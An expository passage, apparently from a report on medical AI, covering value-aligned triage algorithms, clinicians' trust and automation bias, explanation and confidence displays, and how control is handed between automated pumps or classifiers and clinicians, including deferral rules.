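A medic's values affect other people's chances of survival. The clearest problem is affiliation focus, a preference for treating members of one's own group. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment, and it protects the wounded on both sides. An algorithm that copied a medic's strong preference for their own unit could leave a stranger to die while it treated a friend with a lesser injury, and the medic's trust in the algorithm would not justify this.

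Sometimes medical need does not determine who should be treated first. ParaData describes the affiliation questions in the British trials as choices between casualties with comparable injuries. If two soldiers from the same army are equally likely to die without treatment, choosing the one from the medic's own unit does not put a lesser need ahead of a greater one. In the ALIGN example, by contrast, the thief has the more serious injuries, and setting the target to moral desert makes the system treat him second.

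DARPA argues that "one-size-fits-all" values built into an algorithm would not work because combat and commanders' priorities change quickly. This is a good argument against fixing every trade-off in advance, since a shortage of blood may justify a different balance between risk and benefit from one day to the next. But a changing situation does not make a patient's unit medically relevant. The programme also includes specialists in law and ethics, and Turek expected people to be able to override the resulting systems. However, an override helps only if someone is watching, which the second phase's off-the-loop aim would rule out.

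A hospital or army could also measure an attribute without copying it. It could use the same questions to find out how much its medics favour their own and then train them not to. In an algorithm, it could use the user's profile only to choose among the options that medical need leaves open. The designers would have to add that limit, because the alignment method does not include one. Averaged over all six attributes, the best system in the 2024 study followed low targets at least as accurately as high ones, and a low target for fairness means favouritism.

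Software also applies one person's values to more patients. A medic working on her own who is slightly biased towards her own unit affects only the patients she treats. ParaData describes a hope that one experienced medic's principles could guide many others, helping them treat larger groups more quickly. If they followed the biased medic's principles, her bias would affect every casualty they triaged, and no individual medic would have chosen it.

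McVay and colleagues suggest that software could in future help fit treatment to the patient's own priorities and way of life. This suits a decision about one person's care, such as whether to risk an operation to save a limb, but it cannot rank several casualties, because most of them would want to be treated first.

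## Trust, reliance and automation bias

DARPA counts a medic as trusting an algorithm if she is willing to delegate hard decisions to it. Most research on trust in machines uses a broader definition, which the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman published in 1995. *Influences on trust in the use of AI-based triage* (Steerling, Svedberg and colleagues, 2025) quotes it as a common starting point. Under this definition, to trust someone is to accept being vulnerable to their actions because one expects them to do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control them. A woman who falls asleep wearing an insulin pump trusts it in this sense, because she expects it to dose well even though it could harm her and she cannot watch it.

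Reliance is what a person does with a machine's output, and it can differ from trust. A nurse may distrust an oxygen controller but leave it running because she has six other patients. A doctor may say she trusts a dosing program but still recalculate every dose.

Trustworthiness is a property of the machine and its makers. It is how well the system performs, regardless of what anyone thinks of it. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman thought people judge one another on ability, integrity and benevolence. Lee and See later adapted these for automation as performance, process and purpose. For a ventilator, performance would be how often it keeps oxygen in range, and process would be whether it follows its stated safeguards. Purpose would be whether its makers designed it to serve the patient, which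 does not require the ventilator itself to have goodwill.

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman use the word "trust" only when something is at risk, and otherwise speak of "confidence". A doctor who expects a program to solve a textbook case has confidence in it, which becomes trust once the program's answer affects a patient's treatment. Many experiments on trust in medical AI use hypothetical patients, so by this definition they measure confidence.

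Researchers do not apply these distinctions consistently. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 studies and found that only 15 defined trust, each differently.

Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability in the case at hand. Overtrust is more trust than that reliability warrants, and undertrust is less. Wong and colleagues cite the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine as an example of overtrust. Its software failures severely harmed patients when operators relied on it without an independent check. For undertrust, they cite medication warnings, which appear so often that prescribers override many of them, including some that matter.

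A user's trust can match a system's reliability by luck. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) describes a condition from the research literature that is stricter than a match, under which the system's trustworthiness must cause the trust. A doctor who trusts an accurate program because its screen looks professional would also trust an inaccurate one with the same screen.

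### How researchers measure trust and reliance

The simplest way to measure trust is a questionnaire, which records what people say about their trust in a system. Another measure is the acceptance rate, the share of the system's outputs that people follow. To find out whether trust is calibrated, researchers have to calculate the acceptance rate separately for correct and incorrect outputs.

Suppose a program makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right, and three doctors each accept 80 of them.

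| Doctor | Right recommendations accepted (of 90) | Wrong recommendations accepted (of 10) | Acceptance rate | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0 | 80% | 90 |
| B | 72 | 8 | 80% | 74 |
| C | 70 | 10 | 80% | 70 |

The last column assumes that a doctor who rejects a wrong recommendation then decides correctly, and a doctor who rejects a right one decides wrongly. All three doctors have the same acceptance rate and might give the same answers on a questionnaire. But Doctor A rejects every error, Doctor B accepts right and wrong advice equally often, and Doctor C follows the program whenever it is wrong. Separating right from wrong advice also gives the catch rate and the rate of wrong overrides, which determine whether a clinician improves on the machine.

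Measuring automation bias requires a comparison with unaided decisions. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in breast imaging, counts a trainee as showing automation bias if her answer matches the AI's wrong suggestion, but some trainees would have made the same mistake without the AI.

Dose recommendations need a different measure of influence, because a doctor can follow them partway. Researchers divide the change from the dose she planned by the gap between that dose and the recommended one. If she planned 100 millilitres an hour, saw a recommendation of 300 and prescribed 200, the influence was 0.5.

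Few medical studies measure whether clinicians' reliance on a system matches its correctness. Of the 140 studies in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 57 measured trust. Among those, 41 used self-reports, 17 observed behaviour and only 6 linked reliance to correctness. Participants reported higher trust or willingness to use the system in 28 studies, and behaviour changed favourably in 11. Because far fewer studies observed behaviour, this difference does not show that clinicians act differently from what they report. The usual finding of increased trust also does not establish whether clinicians made better decisions. Ten studies reported harmful effects, including clinicians accepting incorrect recommendations.

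### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers study automation bias by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting ratings, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first 10 were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

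| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The size of the effect may differ in practice, where radiologists would use a real tool whose errors might be rarer or easier to recognise.

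*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* provides the missing comparison with unaided reading. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI, looking for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 63.3% of readings without AI and 23.3% with it. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% among very experienced readers. Each group contributed only 30 readings of these scans per condition, so the unchanged figure is weak evidence that very experienced readers avoid automation bias, especially given the mammogram results.

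Language models might make the problem worse, because fluent text can sound more certain than it should. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested how doctors respond to a model's errors. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

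Doctors given the faulty recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Their leading diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician. If the faulty advice affected only the three altered cases, it must have lowered the reasoning score on those cases by about 28 points.

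Part of that loss may reflect the absence of correct advice rather than the influence of faulty advice. The comparison group received correct advice, so the doctors who saw three faulty answers also went without three correct ones. The trial shows that 20 hours of training didn't remove the bias, but it had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training reduced it.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals whose accuracy fell below its starting level when the AI gave wrong advice. The review also reports that people defer to a machine more often when its output is harder to check.

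Automation bias can also affect patients' treatment. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease, cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs to treat the rhythm or prevent clots. The acceptance rate was much lower than in the mammogram experiment, perhaps because doctors could check the tracing themselves.

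Most of these experiments test whether people follow a wrong output. They provide less evidence about the other form of automation bias, in which a clinician doesn't check for a problem because the machine hasn't flagged one. This form matters more for an autonomous medical system, which acts without first giving a recommendation that a clinician could question.

### Ignoring good advice

Clinicians also err by rejecting a machine's information, which five radiology societies call algorithmic aversion in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*. The clinical officers in the Kenyan trial may be an example, since they mostly did not fully follow red alerts that were sound.

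*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) may be evidence of doctors relying too little on a language model. In the study, 50 doctors worked through a set of cases, half with access to a model and half with conventional resources only. Access made no significant difference to the doctors' scores, yet the model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. The doctors with access may have discounted good answers. They may also have asked the model less useful questions than the researchers did, which would be a problem of skill rather than trust.

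### Trust when patients are sicker

Clinicians' trust in AI depends on the patient as well as the system. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 doctors, nurses and other staff in the intensive care units and emergency departments of Emory Healthcare, a hospital group in Atlanta, about whether they would trust AI recommendations for four kinds of patient.

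| Patient | Would trust AI somewhat or strongly | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Stable, on a ward | 75% | 63–85% |
| Deteriorating, on a ward | 47% | 35–60% |
| In the emergency department, not yet diagnosed | 44% | 32–57% |
| Critically ill, in intensive care | 44% | 32–57% |

Strong distrust rose from 2% for stable patients to 12% for the critically ill. The increase could be reasonable even if the AI were equally accurate for everyone, because a wrong dose that causes a stable patient some discomfort could kill someone in shock. It could also reflect a belief that AI is less accurate for complicated patients. The survey didn't give the accuracy of any system, so it cannot show whether the lower trust was calibrated.

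The respondents were volunteers from one hospital group who answered questions about hypothetical patients, and 61% had never used AI in clinical practice. Still, the result is awkward for developers of closed-loop resuscitation, whose machines are intended for the patients with whom these clinicians trust AI least. Darla and colleagues suggest testing a gradual introduction that starts with less severely ill patients. That would build experience, but good performance on stable patients is weak evidence of how a system handles severe bleeding.

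### What patients trust

Patients usually encounter medical AI through a clinician, and how the clinician uses it affects patients' trust. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) reports two online experiments in Germany, with 489 and 570 participants, who imagined four visits to an eye doctor. Depending on the version, the doctor used no AI, AI that highlighted features of the image, or AI that also suggested a diagnosis.

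In the first experiment, participants rated their trust in the decision at 5.00 out of 7 when the AI suggested a diagnosis and 5.37 when it only highlighted features. When the AI suggested a diagnosis, they also found the doctor less trustworthy and felt that their individual circumstances would count for less. Their willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

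The second experiment varied when the doctor saw the AI's output. When she looked at it together with the images, participants again trusted the decision less if the AI had suggested a diagnosis. When she reached her own view first, this difference disappeared. In written comments, participants worried that a wrong output would sway the doctor, as happened in the mammogram experiment. But the participants were not patients, and the scenarios did not tell them whether the AI was right, so the experiments cannot show whether their trust was calibrated.

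Steerling and colleagues interviewed people with direct experience, 14 primary-care professionals and 12 patients in Sweden. Their clinics used an application that asked patients about their symptoms in an automated chat and then sent staff a report on the urgency and possible diagnoses. Three things influenced trust:

- **Accurate information from the patient.** Interviewees thought that physical symptoms were easier to describe than mental ones. One patient had learned to use the keywords that she thought the application recognised.
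- **Agreement with clinical expertise.** The application's questions followed a medical logic, from high priority to low, but professionals also compared its results with their own experience.
- **Supervision.** Both groups expected professionals to protect patients from inaccurate information.

These interviews provide limited evidence about autonomous triage because the patients trusted an arrangement in which a professional read every report. They might feel differently about the same software acting alone. The researchers also recruited patients through the application, so the sample favours people who were comfortable with it.

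### Explanations

An explanation should show what a recommendation is based on, so that a clinician can reject bad advice. If a program recommends more fluid because a slipped cuff gave a blood pressure reading of 60, a doctor who sees that the recommendation is based on that reading can reject it.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) tested whether doctors use explanations this way. The team included Komorowski, who led the work on the AI Clinician. In a simulated intensive care unit, 19 doctors wearing eye-tracking glasses examined a mannequin, a monitor and a chart. An experimenter playing a nurse asked what fluid and vasopressor to give for the next hour. After the doctor answered, a screen showed a safe or unsafe AI recommendation, and the doctor could change the prescription.

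Four explanations appeared beside the recommendation: examples from the training data, how much better the system rated one dose than another, predicted mortality, and which measurements had mattered most. The recommendations were invented, but the explanations imitated types that real systems use.

Doctors' eyes settled on the AI screen more often when its advice was unsafe, an average of 962 times compared with 704 in safe scenarios. Nearly all the extra looks were at the recommendation itself. Each explanation drew about 94 looks in unsafe scenarios and 75 in safe ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study included so few doctors that it could easily have missed a real effect. It also showed all four explanations together, so its results can't show whether one of them would have helped alone.

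The doctors' final vasopressor doses differed from the unsafe recommendations by 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.04 for the safe ones. This is reassuring, although the unsafe recommendations may have been further from what the doctors had already planned to give. For fluid, the differences were similar for safe and unsafe recommendations. On a questionnaire, the doctors rated the overall usefulness of the explanations 3.2 out of 4, but their ratings of each type were unrelated to how often they looked at it. A hospital that chose explanations based on doctors' ratings might therefore choose some that they rarely look at.

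The form of an explanation also matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared formats in radiology. Doctors who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2% more accurate than doctors without a model, and 7.2% more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with no explanation. Doctors who saw a list of possible diagnoses, which is how doctors usually present uncertainty, were 9.7% less accurate than those who saw the reasoning. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, in the trade publication HealthManagement, the list also made doctors more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

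Step-by-step reasoning gives a doctor more places to notice a model's mistake, but it does not always offset the effect of bad advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions helped less-experienced doctors, but biased suggestions removed much of the benefit, and adding step-by-step reasoning did not restore it.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* includes 53 studies that examined explanations or displays of uncertainty. Of these, 38 reported benefits and 22 found that the format mattered, with some formats adding mental effort or encouraging over-reliance; some studies reported both. Explanations can improve decisions, but each design needs testing with both correct and incorrect AI outputs.

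### Confidence displays

A confidence display should direct a clinician's attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong. For this to work, the displayed confidence has to be accurate, meaning that the machine is right about 90% of the time when it displays 90%.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a possible remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to their trial of faulty advice. They gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a rating averaged from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

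This trial provides the most direct evidence for any of the remedies, because the doctors saw wrong advice and half of them, chosen at random, had the display. But it tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light only together. The traffic light is closer to a second opinion than to a measure of ChatGPT's own confidence. The researchers also inserted the errors by hand, and other models may detect such errors easily. If several models made the same mistake because they learned from similar text, the light would turn green beside a wrong answer, and doctors might trust that answer more than they would without the light.

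### Deciding before seeing the output

If a clinician commits to a diagnosis before seeing the machine's answer, that answer cannot shape what she looks for, and any disagreement is easy to see. This order also removed the drop in trust that Schaffernak and colleagues found among members of the public when an AI suggested a diagnosis. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* recommends that systems encourage clinicians to reason independently before they see the output.

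There is less evidence that having clinicians decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces errors. Every doctor in the eye-tracking study prescribed first, so that study can't show what would have happened in the other order. A clinician who has already decided may also defend her first answer when the machine is right, which would replace automation bias with undertrust.

Deciding before seeing the system's output suits diagnosis better than continuous treatment. An insulin pump makes 288 dosing decisions a day, and its wearer cannot work out each one first. The wearer can still make occasional independent judgements, for example by writing down the overnight glucose they expect and comparing it with the record in the morning.

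### Feedback on errors

Telling clinicians when a system was wrong should help them learn where it fails, but one memorable error can also outweigh many successes that nobody noticed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* lists performance feedback among the features associated with better-calibrated trust. It also describes studies in which trust collapsed after people saw an error, even though the system was performing as well as expected.

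Feedback should therefore cover how often the system is right, and in which kinds of cases, as well as individual mistakes. A nurse who hears only that a sepsis alert missed a patient might start ignoring the alert altogether. If she also knows that it misses one septic patient in ten, mostly those whose blood tests are late, she can judge when to check for herself. Hospitals often cannot provide this information, because whether the system was right may become clear only weeks later, at another clinic, or never.

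### Whether calibrated trust is the right aim

Benk and Sokol argue that the focus on trust can get in the way of alignment. They imagine a hiker who asks a program which of two paths to take as a storm approaches. The program correctly picks the shorter one, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on wet ground and injures his head. His trust in the program's answer was justified, but "which path is shorter?" was the wrong question.

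Benk and Sokol distinguish small-world problems, in which the possible outcomes are known, from large-world problems, in which people don't know all the outcomes or even what they are trying to achieve. Calibration requires a right answer to compare the machine's output with, and large-world problems often lack one. They want systems to help people earlier as well, when they are deciding how to choose and which goals and options to consider.

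Medicine has many such problems. A program might correctly predict that an operation gives an 85-year-old man the best chance of living another five years. But if he mainly wants to be at home for his granddaughter's wedding next month, his surgeon could have perfectly calibrated trust in the prediction and still recommend the wrong treatment.

Benk and Sokol recognise that people find it hard to call a decision good when it ends in injury, even if the process was sound. They answer the objection that trust calibration only needs better mathematics by arguing that the mathematics assumes the goals are already settled. They do not claim that trust is irrelevant.

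Their argument applies most strongly to advice. With an autonomous medical system, people have to settle the goals before the machine starts. The woman who wanted a higher glucose target than her clinic did was disagreeing about goals, and more trust in the pump would not have resolved that. Once they had agreed on a target, she still had to decide whether to sleep while the pump pursued it. That depends on how reliable the pump is, because a faulty sensor could harm her even if the target was well chosen. Problems arise when people confuse agreement on goals with reliability, for example if medics trust a triage algorithm because it reflects their values and stop asking whether it can detect internal bleeding.

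### A hard case: right 99 times in 100

Suppose a nurse in a diabetes clinic uses an autonomous program that examines retinal photographs and gives the right result for 99 patients in 100. She has used it for 100 patients and has never seen it make a mistake.

She can conclude less from her experience than it seems. A program with 99% accuracy would make no errors in 100 patients about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and one with 97% accuracy would do so about 5% of the time. A perfect record over 100 patients is therefore compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment had even less evidence, because they saw only ten correct suggestions before a set in which 30% were wrong.

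The nurse may also have missed errors. If the program overlooks early damage, the patient goes home with advice to return in a year, and nobody finds out until then.

A nurse might check every result herself, but that would probably add more errors than it removed. When a machine is right 99% of the time, her checking helps only if the share of the machine's errors she catches is more than 99 times the share of correct results she wrongly overrules. If she caught half of the errors, she would do more harm than good by overruling more than about one correct result in 200.

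A nurse who accepts all of the program's results does not have calibrated trust in it, because the program is unlikely to be equally reliable for every patient. Suppose it makes ten errors in every 1,000 photographs, and five of those errors involve the 50 photographs that are blurred. It would then be wrong for 10% of blurred photographs and about 0.5% of clear ones. The nurse could accept the results for clear photographs and send blurred photographs to a specialist.

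The nurse could not have learned this rule from her own patients. Only about five of her 100 photographs would have been blurred, and the program would have had a 59% chance of getting all five right. The manufacturer could find the pattern by testing thousands of photographs. The nurse can calibrate her trust only if she receives that information with the program.

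## Handing control between machine and clinician

A handover transfers control of a task between a machine and a person, in either direction. The nurse who sends blurred retinal photographs to a specialist arranges a handover herself. The program could do this for her by declining to grade photographs that are too blurred, and the rule would then apply even when she was busy or away.

Handovers take four forms.

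| Form | Who starts it | Example | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferral | The machine, before it acts | A program leaves an unclear photograph to a specialist | Often hours or days |
| Fallback | The machine, when it can't control treatment reliably | A blood-pressure pump loses its signal and holds a fixed dose | Often minutes |
| Override | The clinician, while the machine is still running | An anaesthetist stops the pump because she distrusts its dose | Depends on what she has seen |
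| Return | The clinician, once she is satisfied | She switches automatic control back on | As long as she needs |

A machine can defer badly by keeping a case it should have passed to the clinician, or by passing on a case that the clinician handles worse than the machine would have. In a fallback, the failure is that nobody takes over soon enough.

Some events are hard to classify. Suppose a blood-pressure pump reaches its maximum dose while the patient's pressure is still falling. Nothing has broken and the screen still shows automatic control, so staff may not realize that the pump can no longer control the pressure. This is a fallback, and the pump should alert staff as urgently as it would for a broken sensor.

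### The time a takeover needs

When a machine fails, a takeover has five steps. The system detects the fault, someone notices the alarm, she works out what is happening, she chooses an action, and the action takes effect. The takeover protects the patient only if

detecting + noticing + understanding + choosing + taking effect < time to harm

with both sides measured from the start of the fault.

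How quickly a failure causes harm depends on the device. A person whose insulin pump stops usually has hours before ketoacidosis sets in. A patient whose blood pressure depends on a continuous drug infusion may have only minutes if it stops. If a surgical robot moves towards an artery, there may be less than a second. No surgeon can complete the five steps in that time, so the robot has to stop by itself, as the rabbit-surgery robot did when its arm reached a joint limit.

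### A vasopressor pump loses its pressure signal

A closed-loop vasopressor pump keeps blood pressure near a target with a drug such as norepinephrine. Felippe, Dias and colleagues (2026) report in their review, *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, that clinicians who adjust the drug by hand typically take more than two minutes to respond to a fall in pressure. In the studies they cite from major surgery and critical care, low pressure occurred less than 2% of the time under automatic control and 12–26% of the time under manual control. So when something goes wrong and a clinician takes over from the pump, control of the patient's blood pressure becomes slower.

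The pump's sensor determines which failures are likely. An ordinary arm cuff gives a reading every one to five minutes, and the pump receives no new readings in between. In an early trial of a cuff-based system, monitoring failures interrupted automatic control in 7 of 60 patients, mostly because of shivering. A finger cuff measures every heartbeat but depends on good blood flow to the finger. Shock and vasopressors can reduce that flow, so the signal may deteriorate just when the patient most needs accurate dosing. A catheter in an artery gives the best signal, though air bubbles, kinks and a badly positioned pressure sensor can distort it.

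Suppose the catheter's signal fails just as the patient starts to bleed, and low blood pressure will begin to injure her after five minutes. The table gives the times, in seconds, for three versions of the takeover. Felippe and colleagues give ranges of one to three minutes for an injection of phenylephrine (a faster vasopressor) to work and three to five minutes for a change in a norepinephrine infusion, and the drug delays in the table fall within these ranges. All other times, including the five minutes before injury, are illustrative.

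| Step | Prompt alarm, phenylephrine injection | Prompt alarm, more norepinephrine | Late alarm, phenylephrine injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump detects the fault | 10 | 10 | 120 |
| Anaesthetist notices the alarm | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| She understands the situation | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| She chooses an action | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| The drug takes effect | 120 | 240 | 120 |
| **Total** | **210** | **330** | **320** |

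Only the first takeover finishes within 300 seconds. In the second, the anaesthetist responds just as quickly but chooses a drug change that works too slowly. In the third, the pump keeps using the last good reading for two minutes before raising the alarm. Felippe and colleagues accept this practice for very short gaps but call it hazardous for long ones, because a stale reading of normal pressure makes the treatment look stable.

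The 90 seconds to spare in the first takeover depend on how quickly the clinician notices the alarm. If she is helping another patient and takes two minutes to notice, the total time rises to 310 seconds. A hospital that plans around the typical response time will fail its patients whenever someone is slow, so it needs to know how long the slowest responses take.

Felippe and colleagues also report that systems with an arterial catheter achieve a therapeutic effect 10–30 seconds after detecting a change in blood pressure. This is hard to reconcile with their figure of three to five minutes for norepinephrine, and the longer delay is safer to plan for.

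A good fallback mode gives the anaesthetist more time to respond by slowing changes in the patient's condition. If the pump stops the infusion when it loses the signal, the drug wears off within minutes and the patient's blood pressure may collapse. Holding the last dose is usually better, but it can be dangerous if that dose was a response to a bad reading. For example, a kinked catheter might make the pressure look low, and the pump might raise the dose sharply before it detects the fault. Holding the average dose from the preceding few minutes would reduce this risk. A backup arm cuff would also let the anaesthetist check the pressure without repairing the catheter first.

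None of this helps if the pump never detects the fault. The pressure sensor has to be level with the patient's heart. If someone raises the bed by 20 centimetres and leaves the sensor where it was, the reading will be about 15 millimetres of mercury too high. A pump with a target of 65 would hold the true pressure at about 50. The signal would be smooth and no alarm would sound, so the handover would depend on someone overriding a machine that appears to be working well.

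### Failures in the algorithm and the connections

A pump can also fail when its sensor is working, because some controllers are too sensitive to noise. One system for caesarean deliveries, DIVA, chose between two drugs based on blood pressure and heart rate. Its successor, ADIVA, also changed the speed of injection according to whether pressure was rising or falling. This should have corrected low pressure sooner, but the typical gap between actual and target pressure grew from 9.5% to 13.1%. Felippe and colleagues suggest that the finger-cuff signal was too noisy for the added rule, so the pump reacted to changes that were not real.

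Two of the reviewed studies recorded communication failures between the controller and the infusion pump. In such cases, the controller may calculate the right dose while the pump continues to deliver an old one. Engineers can guard against this by making the pump confirm every command and enter its fallback mode when regular messages stop arriving.

Felippe and colleagues want each hospital to decide in advance who watches the pump and what should trigger a manual takeover. They also want researchers to report how often clinicians take over and how quickly they respond to alarms, which studies often describe but don't measure. The evidence that automatic control keeps pressure closer to target is therefore much better than the evidence that people can take over safely when the automation stops.

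### Giving control back

Returning control to the machine can be as risky as taking it away. While in charge, the anaesthetist may have injected a drug that is still working and that the pump has no record of. If the pump restarts based only on the current blood pressure, its dose will add to hers.

The pump's calculations may also be out of date. Many controllers base part of the dose on the sum of past errors. If that sum keeps growing while the pump is disconnected or already at its maximum dose, the pump will give too much once it regains control. Engineers call this integral windup, and they prevent it by freezing or resetting the sum. Before switching automatic control back on, the anaesthetist should check that the signal is sound, the target still suits the patient and the pump will start close to the dose she is giving.

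### Mode confusion

Mode confusion occurs when someone believes that a machine is in one mode but it is in another. For example, an anaesthetist might silence an alarm during a busy moment, fix the catheter and assume that automatic control has resumed. If the pump is still holding a fixed dose until she intervenes, nobody is adjusting the dose.

Ordinary users of insulin pumps may have to deal with frequent mode changes. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, the first hybrid closed-loop insulin pump, left automatic mode when glucose stayed high for too long, when it had delivered its maximum or minimum dose for too long, or when it could not rely on the sensor. Depending on the cause, it could first deliver insulin at a fixed safe rate for up to 90 minutes before switching to manual mode. To return to automatic mode, the wearer often had to prick a finger and enter the glucose reading. Many early users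 spent much of their time in manual mode, and some stopped using automation altogether.

Each exit from automatic mode protected the wearer from a dose based on doubtful information. But frequent exits woke people at night and gave them more work, and a person who stops using automatic mode loses its protection completely. Later pumps leave automatic mode less readily. The MiniMed 780G can hold its safe rate for up to four hours. Control-IQ and Omnipod 5 keep delivering background insulin when they lose the sensor signal, and resume automatic dosing by themselves when it returns. This spares the wearer a decision, but she may not notice that her pump spent part of the night without sensor readings.

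### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including abnormal events they could not foresee. The operator therefore needs more skill than before, but she gets less practice because the machine does the routine work. She must also watch a machine that rarely fails, and people are poor at paying attention for long periods when nothing happens.

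An anaesthetist who adjusts norepinephrine by hand learns how each patient responds. When she has to take over from an automated pump, she may know only that an alarm is sounding and that the patient has been stable for two hours. She needs to find out how much drug the patient was getting, whether the dose had been rising and what has changed. A display of the last half-hour of pressures and doses would help her find this out faster, but she would still have missed the practice of adjusting the dose herself.

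One response is to keep the clinician involved by requiring her approval before each change the pump makes. Felippe and colleagues warn that this brings back the delay and workload that automation removed. Another response is to let the machine work alone on the cases it handles well and pass the others to the clinician early enough for her to think.

### The deferral rule

A machine should defer a case when its own expected loss is greater than the clinician's expected loss plus the cost of asking her. Let

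- *L* be the loss from an error,
- *m* be the probability that the machine is right on this type of case,
- *h* be the probability that the clinician is right on it,
- *r* be the cost of her review.

The machine should defer if

*L*(1 − *m*) > *L*(1 − *h*) + *r*

Suppose an error carries a loss of 100 and a clinician's review carries a loss of 2. A machine that is right 93% of the time has an expected loss of 7. Deferring to a clinician who is right 95% of the time also has an expected loss of 7, with 5 from errors and 2 from the review, so the two choices are equally good. If the machine were right only 90% of the time, its expected loss would be 10, and deferring would reduce the expected loss by 3 per case.

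Dividing by *L* shows that the machine defers if *h* − *m* > *r*/*L*. In this example, it defers only if the clinician is more than two percentage points better. When errors are more serious, a smaller advantage is enough.

Review takes the clinician's time, and waiting for it can harm patients. A radiologist can read three deferred scans right away, but if she has 60, the last patient may wait until the next day. The machine should then handle some cases itself that it would have passed on if she were less busy.

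A single value for *L* also treats all errors as equally harmful. In breast screening, a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary recall. Suppose a missed cancer carries a loss of 1,000 and the machine gives a 97% probability that a mammogram is clear. Leaving false alarms aside, the expected loss from accepting the machine's reading is 30. If a radiologist would reduce the chance of a missed cancer to 1%, the expected loss is 10 plus 2 for the review, or 12, so the machine should defer the case even though its reading is almost certainly right.

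### How systems learn to defer

The rule depends on how accurate the machine and the clinician are on each type of case, which nobody knows in advance. The oldest method instead sets a fixed penalty for deferring. If that penalty is one-tenth of the penalty for an error, the machine answers only when it is at least 90% confident. This method ignores the clinician's ability, so the machine may hand over cases that she finds even harder.

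Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how a system could jointly learn a classifier, which makes the diagnosis, and a rejector, which decides whether the classifier or the expert should make it. The system learns from past cases that include both the correct answer and the expert's answer. During training, "defer" is a possible answer alongside the diagnoses, and the system gets credit for choosing it whenever the expert was right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the system learns to defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. Mozannar and Sontag note that designers can add a penalty for each consultation. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the penalty for deferring as a weight on the expert's errors plus a fixed amount, as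 in the example above (100 and 2).

Training the classifier together with the rejector, which decides when to defer to the expert, allows the classifier to specialise. Mozannar and Sontag imagine two groups of patients, one of which the expert always diagnoses correctly. A simple classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and does badly on both. If it is trained with the rejector, it can leave the first group to the expert and be fitted to the second. Their chest X-ray experiments used simulated experts, so they tested the mathematics but did not show how radiologists would respond.

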